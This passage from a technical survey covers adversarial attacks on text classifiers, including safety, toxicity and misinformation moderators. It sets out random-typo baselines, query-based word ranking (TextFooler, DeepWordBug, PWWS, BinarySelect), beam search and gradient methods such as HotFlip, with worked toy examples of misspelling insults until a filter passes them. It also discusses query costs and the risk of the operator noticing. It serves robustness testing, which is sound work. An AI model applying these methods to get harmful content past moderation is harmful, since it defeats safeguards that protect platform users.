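A model's score on clean text poorly predicts how well it handles typos. The three models trained on all the data score almost the same on clean text, from 0.929 to 0.938, but range from 0.748 to 0.879 on edited text. Extra training data slightly raised HerBERT's score on clean text and lowered its score on edited text. According to the paper, more data helped both Llama-based models handle the edits, but Llama-PLLuM-8B scored higher on edited text with the middle-sized training set (0.794) than with the largest (0.748).

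Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that small specialised models can be more robust than large general ones. The table supports this for HerBERT but does not show why. HerBERT differs from the others in size, design and tokenizer as well as in language, and Llama-PLLuM-8B, which also had extra training in Polish, lost much more. Changes of around 0.01 in a test of 900 texts may be due to chance.

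Macro F1 does not show which kind of error the typos caused. A classifier that missed 400 of the 700 unsafe texts and flagged no safe ones would score 0.55, and so would one that caught all 700 but flagged 176 of the 200 safe texts. GPT-4.1's 0.542 on edited text could reflect either kind of error or a mixture, but only missed unsafe texts would help an attacker. Its score was not far above the 0.438 that a classifier would get by answering "unsafe" every time.

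The strength of the edits also varied more than the range of 1 to 20 suggests. One operation replaces every Polish letter that has a diacritic with its plain Latin equivalent and counts as a single edit. Largely because of it, the average edit distance was 54.2 characters, about 8.1% of the text. The researchers cite an average similarity of 97.6% between HerBERT embeddings as evidence that the meaning survived, but this may mainly show that HerBERT is insensitive to these edits, as the classification scores already suggest.

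### Other measurements of untargeted noise

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested another Polish classifier built on HerBERT, which assigns five separate labels, including hate, crime and self-harm. They applied six kinds of edit to 520 prompts without consulting the classifier's scores. Macro F1 over the five labels fell from 0.496 to an average of 0.405, and 8.7% of the individual label decisions changed. Repeating letters reduced macro F1 the most, to 0.296, followed by a heavy combination of edits (0.343), inserted spaces (0.409) and digits in place of letters (0.415). Look-alike letters (0.477) and removing Polish diacritics (0.486) had little effect, perhaps because the classifier had seen both during training. These figures are rough because each label counts equally in the average, although 505 of the prompts concern crime and only four are vulgar.

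Abusaqer and Saquer (2026), in *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA*, measured how accurately RoBERTa sorts hateful tweets by target, such as age, religion or gender. They used 3,000 tweets and three rates of character edits:

| Edit | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 92.5% | 85.5% | 76.7% |
| Substitution | 92.2% | 86.3% | 79.3% |
| Insertion | 93.4% | 87.9% | 81.3% |

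Accuracy on the unedited tweets was 97.5%. The steep decline is less surprising given that editing 15% of characters puts an error in more than half of all five-letter words. Every tweet in the data is hateful, so a mistake means the classifier assigned the wrong type of hate, and the results do not show how many hateful tweets a moderation system would miss. RoBERTa scored 2.5 points higher on the unedited sample than in the paper's main test, possibly because some of these tweets were in its training data.

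*SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tests how well twelve language models moderate Chinese text after changes to the written form of characters. Their pooled accuracy fell by 5.0 points. The benchmark counts missed violations separately from false alarms, which avoids the ambiguity in the PL-Guard scores.

Untargeted edits can also correct a classifier's mistakes. In the spam test by Hummel and colleagues, the classifier missed one of the displayed messages, giving it a spam probability near 0, but replacing a few characters raised the probability to nearly 1. Such corrections offset new errors in overall accuracy, so the change in accuracy understates how many verdicts the typos changed. The attack success rate avoids this problem because it counts only new misses.

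### What the baseline shows about a classifier

Testing with random typos measures how reliable a classifier is in ordinary use. People mistype both harmless and abusive messages, and a platform needs to know how often this causes false positives and false negatives. A threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate on clean text may give a different rate on mistyped text. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, found a similar problem in models that choose between options described in words. A threshold that guaranteed a certain accuracy on clean text no longer did so after ordinary typing errors.

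The random success rate also estimates the least that a careless or unskilled adversary achieves. Someone who scatters typos at the tested rate, without knowing the classifier or getting feedback, has about that chance of success on one attempt. More attempts can only raise the chance that at least one gets through.

The random baseline doesn't reliably measure the worst case. Suppose a tester has 900 texts like the fifty-word example, each with three insults, and makes one attempt on each text by misspelling three random words. The chance that any text gets past the toy classifier is 4.5%, so the tester will probably measure an attack success rate of 0%. Misspelling the three insults instead would get all 900 texts past it. A much larger random test would find some successes, but the rate would still be about 1 in 19,600.

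Brom reports that a single typo can change a classifier's decision even when it assigned that decision a probability of 0.9999 on the original text. In the film review experiment by Sun and colleagues, a single guided typo did far more damage than a random one.

### Recognising a poor baseline

If the result hardly changes as the edit rate rises, the edits are probably too weak. Abusaqer and Saquer also replaced words with slang at rates of 10, 20 and 30%. RoBERTa's accuracy was 97.53% at all three rates, compared with 97.50% before, a difference of one tweet in 3,000. The tweets probably contained few words from the replacement list, so raising the rate didn't replace any more of them. Counting how many tweets changed would show whether this is right. Hummel and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed edits in their spam test cannot establish broad robustness.

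A classifier can also appear robust to edits because its training data included the test texts. Górski and colleagues' classifier showed no loss in performance on the edited PL-Guard texts, but they excluded the result after finding that the classifier's training data contained 899 of the 900 original texts and 765 of the 900 edited ones. An unusually small loss is therefore a reason to check the training data for both the original and edited test texts.

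At the other extreme, the edits may make the text unreadable. *IndicDetect* (2026), which tests detectors of machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, deletes each character with probability 0.5 and describes this as imitating natural typing errors. At that rate, "idiot" survives intact one time in 32, and the toy sentence might become "Yur aomlt do". A classifier that allows this has made no mistake, because no reader would recognise an insult.

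A random baseline that destroys too much text can make guided edits look weak. In *Calling the Bluff* (2026), deleting 30% of characters at random cut the F1 of a detector of harmful chat by 9.6%, while the guided method TextFooler succeeded on only 6% of texts. These figures measure different things, so they do not show which method did more damage. The paper also attributes the drop from random deletion to lost information, whereas TextFooler tries to preserve meaning.

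Human readers can set the upper limit on the edit rate. The tester shows them texts edited at several rates and keeps only the rates at which they label the edited texts about as consistently as the originals. Within that range, the tester can also place the random edits at the same positions as the guided ones. Chan and colleagues did this by putting a random token wherever their guided method had replaced one, so any difference in the result came from the choice of replacement.

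## Ranking words by querying the classifier

A tester who can see a classifier's score but not its internals can find the influential words by removing words one at a time and recording how far the score falls. This takes about one query per word before the tester has tried any usable edits. Whether these extra queries are worthwhile depends mainly on how many words have to change.

### The deletion score

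The simplest estimate of word importance is the drop in the score when the word disappears:

$$I(w) = F(x) - F(x \setminus w)$$

Here $F(x)$ is the classifier's score for the text $x$, and $x \setminus w$ is the same text without the word $w$. A negative value means the word made the text look more harmless, so misspelling it would probably raise the score.

The toy classifier gives "You are a complete idiot" a probability of 0.89. Without "idiot" the probability is 0.25, so the word's importance is 0.64. "Complete" has an importance of 0.07, "you" has 0.03, and "are" and "a" have 0. The tester has now sent six texts, the original and five shortened ones, and needs a seventh query to confirm that "You are a complete idoit" passes.

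Seven queries is inefficient for this sentence, because misspelling one word at a time in random order, without repeats, takes three tries on average to reach "idiot".

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, use the deletion score in TextFooler, with an extra term for deletions that change the classifier's label from $Y$ to some other label $Z$:

$$I(w) = \big[F_Y(x) - F_Y(x \setminus w)\big] + \big[F_Z(x \setminus w) - F_Z(x)\big]$$

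With two labels, the second bracket always equals the first, so the rule doubles the importance of "idiot" to 1.28. This doesn't change the order of the words, because a deletion that changes the label already lowers the score more than one that doesn't. The order can change when there are three or more labels. Suppose a text has probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Deleting one word gives 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, so the first label drops by 0.14 but remains the most likely. Deleting another gives 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, so the first label drops by only 0.10, but the second is now the most likely. The second bracket then adds 0.20, which raises this word's importance to 0.30 and ranks it first.

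### Other ways to score a word

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, presented DeepWordBug, which misspells the most important words. They tested four scores. The first puts a token for "unknown word" in place of the word instead of deleting it, which keeps the other words in their positions:

$$I_{\text{unknown}}(w_i) = F(w_1, \dots, w_i, \dots, w_n) - F(w_1, \dots, \text{unknown}, \dots, w_n)$$

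The next two suit networks that read a text in sequence. The left-to-right score measures how much the word adds to everything before it, and the right-to-left score how much it adds to everything after it:

$$I_{\text{left}}(w_i) = F(w_1, \dots, w_i) - F(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

$$I_{\text{right}}(w_i) = F(w_i, \dots, w_n) - F(w_{i+1}, \dots, w_n)$$

The combined score is $I_{\text{left}} + \lambda I_{\text{right}}$, where the tester chooses the weight $\lambda$. It takes about twice as many queries as either part. All of these scores agree on the toy sentence, because the toy classifier simply adds up its weights:

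| Word | Deletion or unknown token | Left to right | Right to left |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| are | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| complete | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| idiot | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

They differ on trained networks. Gao and colleagues made up to 30 character edits per text on eight datasets, including news, reviews and spam. They targeted an LSTM that reads whole words and a convolutional network that reads single characters. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each network lost, averaged over the datasets.

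| How the method chose the places | Word-reading LSTM | Character-reading network |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 7% | 11% |
| Unknown-token score | 63% | 49% |
| Left-to-right score | 44% | 11% |
| Right-to-left score | 68% | 32% |
| Combined score | 64% | 30% |

The left-to-right score did no better than chance against the character-reading network, so a ranking that works on one design can be useless on another. Only the unknown-token score did well on both designs.

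The LSTM result for random edits is somewhat suspect. The news items in one dataset average 41 words, and each edit turns a word into an unknown token, so making 30 edits removes nearly three quarters of a typical item. Yet placing the edits at random lowered accuracy only from 90.5% to 89.3%. The random control is worth rerunning before anyone uses these results to judge how much guided choice helps.

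A word can be important and still be useless to the tester, if no permitted replacement lowers the score. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), a method from 2019, takes this into account. As *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes it, PWWS tries every WordNet synonym for each word, keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most, and only then ranks the words. Yoo and colleagues describe the ranking score as a product:

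$$H(w) = I_{\text{unknown}}(w) \times \max_{c}\,\big[F(x) - F(x \text{ with } c \text{ for } w)\big]$$

The maximum runs over the permitted replacements $c$. Suppose one word has an importance of 0.6 but its best synonym lowers the score by only 0.02, while another has an importance of 0.2 and a synonym that lowers the score by 0.15. The products are 0.012 and 0.030, so PWWS edits the second word first. However, it has to query the classifier on every replacement for every word before the search begins.

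### From a ranking to an edited text

DeepWordBug makes no further queries once it has ranked the words. It goes down the list and makes a random letter change in each word until it reaches the edit limit.

Published results labeled "DeepWordBug" may come from a different search. The recipe of that name in TextAttack, a widely used software library, combines the typo operations with the library's general greedy search, which checks the classifier's score as it goes. A tester comparing two "DeepWordBug" figures needs to know which version produced each.

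TextFooler also works through its ranking in a fixed order, after dropping function words such as "the" and "when". For each remaining word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, discards those with the wrong part of speech or a low similarity score, and queries the classifier with each of the others. If any change the label, it picks the one that keeps the text closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the original label and moves on to the next word. *Semantic Stealth* (2024) explains that such searches are called greedy because they take the largest immediate gain regardless of later consequences.

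A greedy search with re-scoring chooses each word as it goes instead of following a fixed order. At each step it tries every replacement for every word it has not yet changed, keeps the single best edit, and repeats this on the new text. Beam search does the same but keeps the best $b$ partly edited versions at each step, so an edit that looks weak at first can still lead to a success. With $b = 1$, beam search is the same as greedy re-scoring.

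These searches need very different numbers of queries. Consider the fifty-word text with three insults from the toy classifier, assuming each word has ten possible misspellings. A fixed-order search uses 51 queries to rank the words and at most 30 more to try ten misspellings for each of the top three, for a total of up to 81. Greedy re-scoring tries 500 edits in the first step, 490 in the second and up to 480 in the third, for a total of up to 1,470. A beam of eight repeats the second and third steps for each version it keeps, which raises the total to as many as 8,260. In general, the number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text for a fixed-order search and with the square of the length for the other two.

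### When ranking is worth its queries

If a single word decides the verdict and there is only one misspelling to try per word, ranking never pays. It takes $n + 2$ queries for a text of $n$ words, and random trials without repetition take $(n+1)/2$ on average. The balance shifts when $m$ words have to change together, because random trials then have to find the right combination. The averages are

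$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\binom{n}{m} + 1\right] \text{ for random trials} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 + n + m \text{ for ranking.}$$

With two decisive words out of five, random trials are still cheaper, at 5.5 queries against 8. With two out of ten, they need 23 and ranking needs 13. For three insults in fifty words the gap is enormous:

| Method on the fifty-word text | Average queries | Words misspelled at the end |
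|---|---|---|
| Three random words per try, never the same three twice | 9,800 | 3 |
| One more random word per try, keeping all earlier edits | 38 | 38 |
| Deletion ranking, then the top words in order | 54 | 3 |

Accumulating random edits takes fewer queries than ranking, but it misspells three quarters of the text. A tester who can see the score could undo every edit that has no effect, which would leave three misspellings after about 38 tries. Undoing edits this way is itself a form of guidance, and it takes many more queries when each word has several possible replacements. With ten misspellings per word, trying all ten each time would take about 380 queries, while ranking would take 81 because it uses only one query on each unimportant word.

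Experiments on BERT show the same tradeoff between queries and edits. Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler's word ranking with choosing positions at random, changing the same share of words in both cases. Both versions used the classifier's scores to choose synonyms.

| Texts | Words changed | Accuracy before | After, ranked places | After, random places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (MR) | 16.7% | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
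| News topics (AG) | 22.0% | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 18.5% | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

On the film reviews, these figures amount to an attack success rate of 87% with ranking and 21% without. Yoo and colleagues found a much smaller gap between deletion ranking and random order for BERT on Yelp reviews, from 0.4 to 20 percentage points depending on the source of replacement words. The datasets, validity rules and stopping rules all differ. Yoo's random search could keep changing words until it succeeded or had nothing left to change, so it made up for bad choices with more edits. Ranking seems to reduce the number of edits needed more than it raises the eventual success rate, and comparing it with a random control that has no edit limit will understate its value.

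Jin and colleagues also found it easy to make BERT and the other classifiers call a real news article fake, but much harder to make them call a fake one real. Getting a violation past a content classifier corresponds to the harder direction, so a success rate that pools both directions could overstate that risk.

### What a more thorough search gains

Yoo and colleagues compared searches under the same rules. They attacked a BERT and an LSTM classifier on Yelp reviews, film review sentences and SNLI, using three sources of replacement words, each with its own similarity checks. No search could change the same word twice.

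The table shows their results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with replacements from HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings down into basic units. Query counts are averages per success. The last column covers only texts on which every search succeeded.

| Search | Success | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 72.3% | 279 | 7.5% |
| Deletion ranking | 91.9% | 364 | 5.1% |
| PWWS ranking | 95.1% | 1,300 | 3.1% |
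| Greedy with re-scoring | 93.2% | 3,668 | 2.5% |
| Beam search, width 8 | 95.6% | 19,810 | 2.4% |

Beam search used 54 times as many queries as deletion ranking, and its success rate was less than 4 percentage points higher. But it changed half as many words, which may matter more to a tester who needs the edits to go unnoticed. When replacements came from word embeddings and the checks were stricter, beam search had a success rate of 42.7%, 9 percentage points above deletion ranking, and used 29 times as many queries.

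PWWS does well in the table, but Yoo's group questions its usefulness. In their experiments, it succeeded on an average of 2.5% fewer texts than greedy re-scoring and used more queries in 8 of 15 cases.

On the short sentence pairs of SNLI, greedy re-scoring used fewer queries than ranking. With embedding replacements it needed 7 queries per success, compared with 22 for deletion ranking, and it succeeded slightly more often (19.8% against 18.5%). Each re-scoring query tests a permitted edit that could succeed, whereas a deletion query only helps rank the words. When there are few words and few replacements, trying every replacement takes fewer queries than ranking the words first. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranking for longer ones.

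### Beam search against misinformation classifiers

Fazla and colleagues took the thorough approach with an extended version of BeamAttack. They rank the words by replacing each with a mask token. RoBERTa then proposes words that fit the context, and the search can also delete a word or leave it alone. It continues until it has several versions that change the verdict, usually ten, and picks the one with the highest BLEURT similarity to the original. These are their results against BERT classifiers on BODEGA's five tasks, next to DeepWordBug's:

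| Task | DeepWordBug success | Queries | BeamAttack success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | 29% | 396 | 100% | 4,328 |
| Propaganda | 36% | 27 | 98% | 1,373 |
| Fact-checking | 53% | 54 | 100% | 1,391 |
| Rumours | 23% | 233 | 80% | 10,619 |
| COVID-19 claims | 39% | 61 | 98% | 2,629 |

The rumour task is a clear exception to the claim in the paper's abstract of success on over 99% of texts. The table also can't isolate the benefit of beam search, because DeepWordBug can only misspell words, while BeamAttack can replace or remove them. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two methods, as well as the frequent changes of meaning that human judges found in BeamAttack's edits. BeamAttack used "advertisement" as a replacement 488 times, apparently because the word moved the classifiers' scores.

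The number of words changed in the news articles is also uncertain. The paper's text gives their average length as 1,972 words, but its table of datasets lists 1,972 characters and 314 words. Changing 4.8% of the words would mean about 95 changes by the text's figure, or about 15 by the table's.

Widening the beam soon stopped raising the success rate. The researchers tested 30 propaganda texts against a RoBERTa classifier already trained on edited texts, increasing the beam width and the number of replacements per word together. A width of 10 succeeded on 93% of the texts with 531 queries per text, and a width of 20 succeeded on all of them with 1,334. A width of 100 took 16,500 queries per text and could improve only the quality of the edits, raising average BLEURT similarity from 0.56 at width 20 to 0.63.

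They also tried a more elaborate ranking method, LIME, which, like the related method SHAP, estimates each word's contribution from the scores of many altered copies of the text, here 500. Against BERT on the fact-checking task, every attempt succeeded with both LIME and plain masking. LIME raised BLEURT similarity from 0.82 to 0.84 but used 5,520 queries per text instead of 733. On the rumour task, LIME lowered the success rate from 90% to 70% and nearly tripled the queries. The trials were small, but they give little reason to prefer LIME to plain masking when queries are scarce.

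### Finding important words with fewer queries

Even at one query per word, long texts require many queries. TextFooler needed an average of 357 queries on 43-word news items and 4,403 on 885-word articles, including queries for testing synonyms.

Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, rank words with fewer queries by repeatedly halving the text. Their method deletes each half in turn and records the classifier's score. It keeps the half whose deletion caused the larger drop, splits that half the same way, and continues until one word is left. A 64-word text takes six splits with two queries each, so the method finds a word in $2\log_2 64 = 12$ queries instead of 64. Because it stores the scores, finding the second word takes at most ten more queries.

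The halving search may not find the most important word. Suppose a 64-word text has one "idiot" in its first half and twelve copies of "you" in its second. In the toy classifier, "idiot" contributes 3.2 to $z$ and the twelve copies of "you" contribute 3.6 together, so the search chooses the second half and ends on a single "you", which contributes only 0.3. Ghosh and Rusert found that in 583 of 1,000 IMDB film reviews, the word with the highest deletion score was not among the first ten that halving found.

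They then used both methods to choose words for synonym replacement, with a limit of 15 changed words per text. Against BERT, the results were:

| Texts | Queries, deletion | Queries, halving | Accuracy after, deletion | Accuracy after, halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 222 | 150 | 47.2% | 52.6% |
| IMDB film reviews | 317 | 173 | 54.4% | 70.0% |
| News topics (AG) | 125 | 127 | 62.6% | 64.4% |

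On the Yelp reviews, halving saved about a third of the queries, and the attack success rate fell from 53% to 47%. The paper's abstract uses this example, which is one of the better results. On the film reviews the success rate fell from 44% to 28%, and on the short news items halving saved no queries. Halving also loses its advantage when many words have to change, because the search then explores most of the text and uses extra queries on the splits. Without the 15-word limit, halving took 526 queries per film review against DistilBERT, while deletion took 407.

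Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, save queries by learning from the texts they have already attacked. They train a logistic regression, a simple model with the same form as the toy classifier, to predict whether a past query succeeded from the words it contained. Its coefficients then rank the words of the next text without any new queries. On IMDB reviews, using this ranking in TextFooler reduced the average number of queries from 1,134 to 430 and left BERT's accuracy about as low as before (12.1% against 13.6%). The share of changed words rose from 6.1% to 8.7%, presumably because a general ranking fits each text less well. The method needs a batch of texts aimed at one classifier. Whether a ranking learned on one model transfers to another is a separate question.

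### Where the ranking goes wrong

Redundant cues can make the most important words look unimportant. Suppose the toy classifier counted "idiot" only once per text. It would give "You idiot, you complete idiot" a $z$ of 2.4. Deleting either "idiot" would leave $z$ unchanged, so both would get an importance of 0 and rank below "complete" and "you". A search that keeps only edits that lower the score, as TextFooler does, would misspell "complete" and both copies of "you", bringing $z$ down to 1.2. It would then reject a misspelling of either "idiot", because changing one alone doesn't lower the score. The tester would record a failure, although misspelling just the two copies of "idiot" gives a $z$ of -0.8 and gets the text past the classifier.

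Re-scoring would not solve this, because misspelling only one of the two insults never appears to help. A beam search that keeps four candidates would solve it, because it keeps a version with one insult misspelled after the first step and misspells the other in the second. A low success rate from a greedy search is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is robust, at least for texts that repeat the same violation in several places.

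Words that affect the score together cause a different error. Imagine a classifier that starts from -1, adds 2 for the phrase "drop dead" and 1.5 for "idiot", and flags any score of 0 or more. It gives "Drop dead, idiot" a score of 2.5. Deleting "drop" or "dead" lowers the score by 2, so both rank above "idiot". Once the tester misspells "drop", "dead" no longer adds anything to the score. A search in fixed order still tries "dead" next, wasting an edit or at least some queries. Re-scoring the remaining words after the first edit would put "idiot" next, and the search would finish with two edits.

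The deletion score is also a poor guide for some edits, such as misspellings. It measures the effect of removing a word entirely, but a misspelling leaves fragments that a modern model can partly interpret. The word with the highest deletion score may be one whose misspellings the model has learned to recognise. Testing actual misspellings of the few highest-ranked words would reveal this with few extra queries.

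Coarse outputs can make it impossible to rank the words. In the fifty-word text with three insults, the toy probability is 0.9995, and deleting one insult lowers it to 0.988. A service that reports two decimal places would show 1.00 and 0.99, which is just enough to identify the insults. With one decimal place, every deletion would appear to have no effect. Labels alone would also show no change here, but they are enough for a sentence with a single insult, because deleting that word changes the label.

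Hiding the score makes the classifier harder to measure, but the three misspellings that get the text past it still work. Larger deletions can still be informative. If a tester removes 25 of the 50 words at random, all three insults disappear about 12% of the time, and the label then changes. A tester who gets a low success rate with rounded scores or labels should therefore repeat the test with full scores before calling the classifier robust.

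A query limit can stop the method before it produces anything. A tester allowed 40 queries, for example, can't finish ranking the words in a fifty-word text. Yoo and colleagues found that random order beat deletion ranking at the lowest query limits. Even without a formal cap, cost and the risk of detection may limit queries. Li and Yang estimated that an attack with 1,000 queries would cost between $0.50 and $1 per text at Google's cloud prices, and noted that so many near-identical submissions might alert the operator.

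## Choosing edits from gradients and other model internals

Ranking words by deletion takes one query per word. A tester who has the classifier's weights can estimate the effects of many changes at once. One forward pass (running the text through the network) and one backward pass (working back from the result to compute the gradients) are enough to score every possible token at every position. These estimates can be wrong, so the results depend heavily on whether the tester checks them before using them.

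### The HotFlip estimate

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used gradients to choose both where to edit a text and what to put there. They took gradients of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is. For a violating text, the usual loss is $L = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to a violation. An edit that raises the loss therefore lowers $p$ and moves the text towards being allowed.

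Suppose token $a$ stands at position $i$, with embedding $e_a$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss for that embedding. Replacing $a$ with $b$ moves the embedding by $e_b - e_a$. Over a small distance the loss changes roughly in a straight line, so the change is about the movement multiplied by the slope:

$$L(b) - L(a) \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot g$$

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead write the formula using a list that has a 1 for the character present and a 0 for every other character in the alphabet. The gradient for $b$'s entry equals $e_b \cdot g$, so subtracting the gradient for $a$'s entry gives the same estimate.

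Take a two-number embedding $e_a = (1, 1)$ and a gradient $g = (0.5, -1.0)$, with two candidate replacements. The true changes in the last column are invented, as if the tester had run the classifier on each edited text:

| Replacement | Movement | Estimated change in loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 × 0.5 + 0 × (-1.0) = 0.5 | 0.6 |
| (1, -0.5) | (0, -1.5) | 0 × 0.5 + (-1.5) × (-1.0) = 1.5 | 0.2 |

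The estimate ranks the second candidate above the first, but the first is better. If the text starts with a probability of 0.89, like the toy insult, its loss is 0.12. The second candidate raises the loss to 0.32, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73, so the text stays flagged at a threshold of 0.5. The first candidate raises the loss to 0.72, which lowers the probability to 0.49, and the text is no longer flagged.

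The gradient estimate fails because it ignores how the slope changes between the original token and its replacement. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance between their embeddings, which can be large. A careful tester therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist edits, then runs the classifier on each one and keeps the edit that raises the loss most.

Checking a shortlist of edits still takes much less computation than trying every edit. The toy sentence has 20 letters, and each could become any of 25 others, so an exact search for the best single change would run the classifier 500 times. The gradient method estimates the effects of all 500 changes from one forward and one backward pass, then checks the top ten with ten more forward passes.

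To choose several edits, HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each one and adds up the estimates, usually in a beam search. An insertion or deletion shifts the later characters in the word, so HotFlip scores it as a series of replacements. It then divides the total by the length of the combined movement, because an edit that shifts many characters would otherwise look too effective.

The formula works better for classifiers that take single characters as input than for those that take word pieces. In a model like BERT, it can score replacing one token with another, but a misspelling usually turns one token into several, which have no single $e_b$. The tester can still use gradients to choose the word, but then has to run the classifier on the actual misspellings. The chosen tokens may also be split differently when the written text is tokenized again, so success has to be measured on that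 text.

### Tests on classifiers that read characters

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a network that sorts news items into four topics. They allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters and rejected any change that produced another word in the vocabulary. With a beam of ten, HotFlip made the network choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the items. To get a wrong topic at 50% confidence, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. HotFlip did considerably better than a search that queried the classifier with random character changes. The edits had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy was 87.5% on the original items and 85.7% on the edited ones.

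This is partly because such a network builds a word's representation from its characters, so a single change can move the word close to an unrelated one. After "local" became "loral", its nearest neighbours were "moral" and "coral". After "past" became "pas!t", its nearest neighbour was "pasturing".

The same method had little success with whole words. Against a classifier of film reviews, the researchers required each replacement to have an embedding similarity of at least 0.8 and the same part of speech as the original, and they ruled out common function words and other forms of the same word. The gradient could identify damaging replacements, but few met these rules, and HotFlip found only 41 successful edits of one or two words, for 2% of the correctly classified reviews. Some of these edits were odd. In one very negative review, for example, changing "good" to "terrific" made the classifier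 label it positive.

In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) compared HotFlip with random edits on a toxicity classifier they trained on Wikipedia comments. The classifier takes characters as input and has an attention layer, which gives each character a weight in the final decision. They counted how many characters each method had to change before the classifier stopped labeling a toxic comment as toxic. About 15% of the comments consist mostly of repeated profanities, so they also reported the average without those comments.

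| Method | Characters changed, all comments | Without repeated profanities |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip with a re-checked shortlist | 3.2 | 1.66 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 |
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 |
| HotFlip, no beam | 13.8 | 2.24 |
| Random place, random character | 56.0 | 24.57 |
| Place with the most attention, random character | 70.6 | 36.09 |

On ordinary comments, HotFlip without a beam or a shortlist needed about a tenth as many changes as random editing. This version always makes the edit that the gradient estimate ranks highest, so its advantage comes from the gradient rather than from trying many edits and keeping the best. However, the gradient guides both where to edit and which character to use, and the experiment didn't test using it for only one of these choices.

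The beam made little difference for ordinary comments but a large one for comments with repeated profanities. Judging from the averages, the profane comments took roughly 80 changes without a beam and 18 with a beam of ten. A greedy search also failed on comments with repeated insults against one version of the toy classifier.

Re-checking the shortlist reduced the number of changes from 4.5 to 3.2, even with a beam of only three, but took nearly three times as long per comment. The delay is worth accepting when a tester wants to find the smallest edit that fools the classifier, but it may be too long when there are a hundred thousand comments to edit.

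Choosing where to edit by attention did worse than choosing at random, and Gil and colleagues don't explain why. If the same character kept getting the most attention after each change, the method would have kept editing a place it had already changed, much as Sun and colleagues' gradient method kept returning to words that already had typos.

### Searching between the words

HotFlip uses one gradient to find a token that lies in a promising direction. An alternative is to move the embeddings by gradient ascent and look for real tokens afterwards. Gradient ascent computes the gradient, takes a small step that raises the loss, and repeats from the new point. A common version moves every entry of the embedding by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, and keeps each entry within $\varepsilon$ of its starting value.

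Slightly changing every pixel of an image still produces an image, but slightly changing the embedding of a word such as "idiot" usually produces a list of numbers that matches no token. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022) gives this as the reason methods designed for images do not carry over directly to text. A search that changes embeddings therefore ends by replacing each changed embedding with the nearest one in the model's table. Furniturewala and Zubiaga used a method of this kind against toxicity classifiers.

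In the earlier example, the search starts at (1, 1), and the gradient (0.5, -1.0) means that the first number should go up and the second down. A step of 0.4 leads to (1.4, 0.6). The nearest token is still the original, at a distance of 0.57, so snapping undoes the step. If the gradient's signs stay the same, a second step leads to (1.8, 0.2). Now (2, 1) is nearest, at a distance of 0.82, compared with 1.06 for (1, -0.5) and 1.13 for the original. The search has found the better candidate, which HotFlip had ranked second. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, it would always have snapped back to the original word.

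Taking several gradient steps lets the search account for the curvature of the loss, which a single HotFlip estimate ignores. The search can also change all the words at once, and so find edits that work only in combination. But snapping replaces each vector with the nearest token regardless of the loss, which can undo the search's progress. A classifier may misclassify the unsnapped vectors but correctly classify every real text nearby, so a success rate measured before snapping describes inputs that nobody can type. Tokens with nearby embeddings can also differ in meaning, so the edited texts need the same validity checks as any others.

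### Using internals to choose the place

Many tests use a model's internals only to choose which words to edit, then apply random typos to those words. They choose the words with attribution methods, which estimate how much each word contributed to the classifier's output. Researchers developed most of these methods to explain classifiers' decisions.

The simplest score is the size of the gradient. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, add it up over the tokens $j$ that make up a word:

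$$I_{\text{size}}(w) = \sum_{j \in w} \lVert g_j \rVert$$

The double bars stand for the length of $g_j$ as a vector, which is 1.12 for (0.5, -1.0). Yoo's group also uses the length but averages over the tokens instead of adding them, which can change the ranking. If "compelte" breaks into three tokens, each with a gradient of length 0.2, and "idiot" is a single token with a gradient of length 0.5, adding gives "compelte" 0.6 and ranks it first, while averaging gives it 0.2 and ranks "idiot" first.

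The gradient's length has no sign, so a word that makes a text look harmless can rank as high as an insult. Gradient times input, $e \cdot g$, keeps the sign. By the HotFlip formula, replacing a word with a blank whose embedding is all zeros changes the loss by an estimated $(0 - e_a) \cdot g$, or minus the gradient times input. In the example, $e_a \cdot g$ is 0.5 - 1.0 = -0.5, so blanking the word should raise the loss by about 0.5. This method estimates a deletion score from one gradient instead of measuring it with a query.

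Both scores can miss a word whose effect has levelled off. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging over a whole path. It starts from a baseline $\bar{e}$, such as a text of blanks, moves in a straight line to the real text, and collects gradients of the score $F$ along the way:

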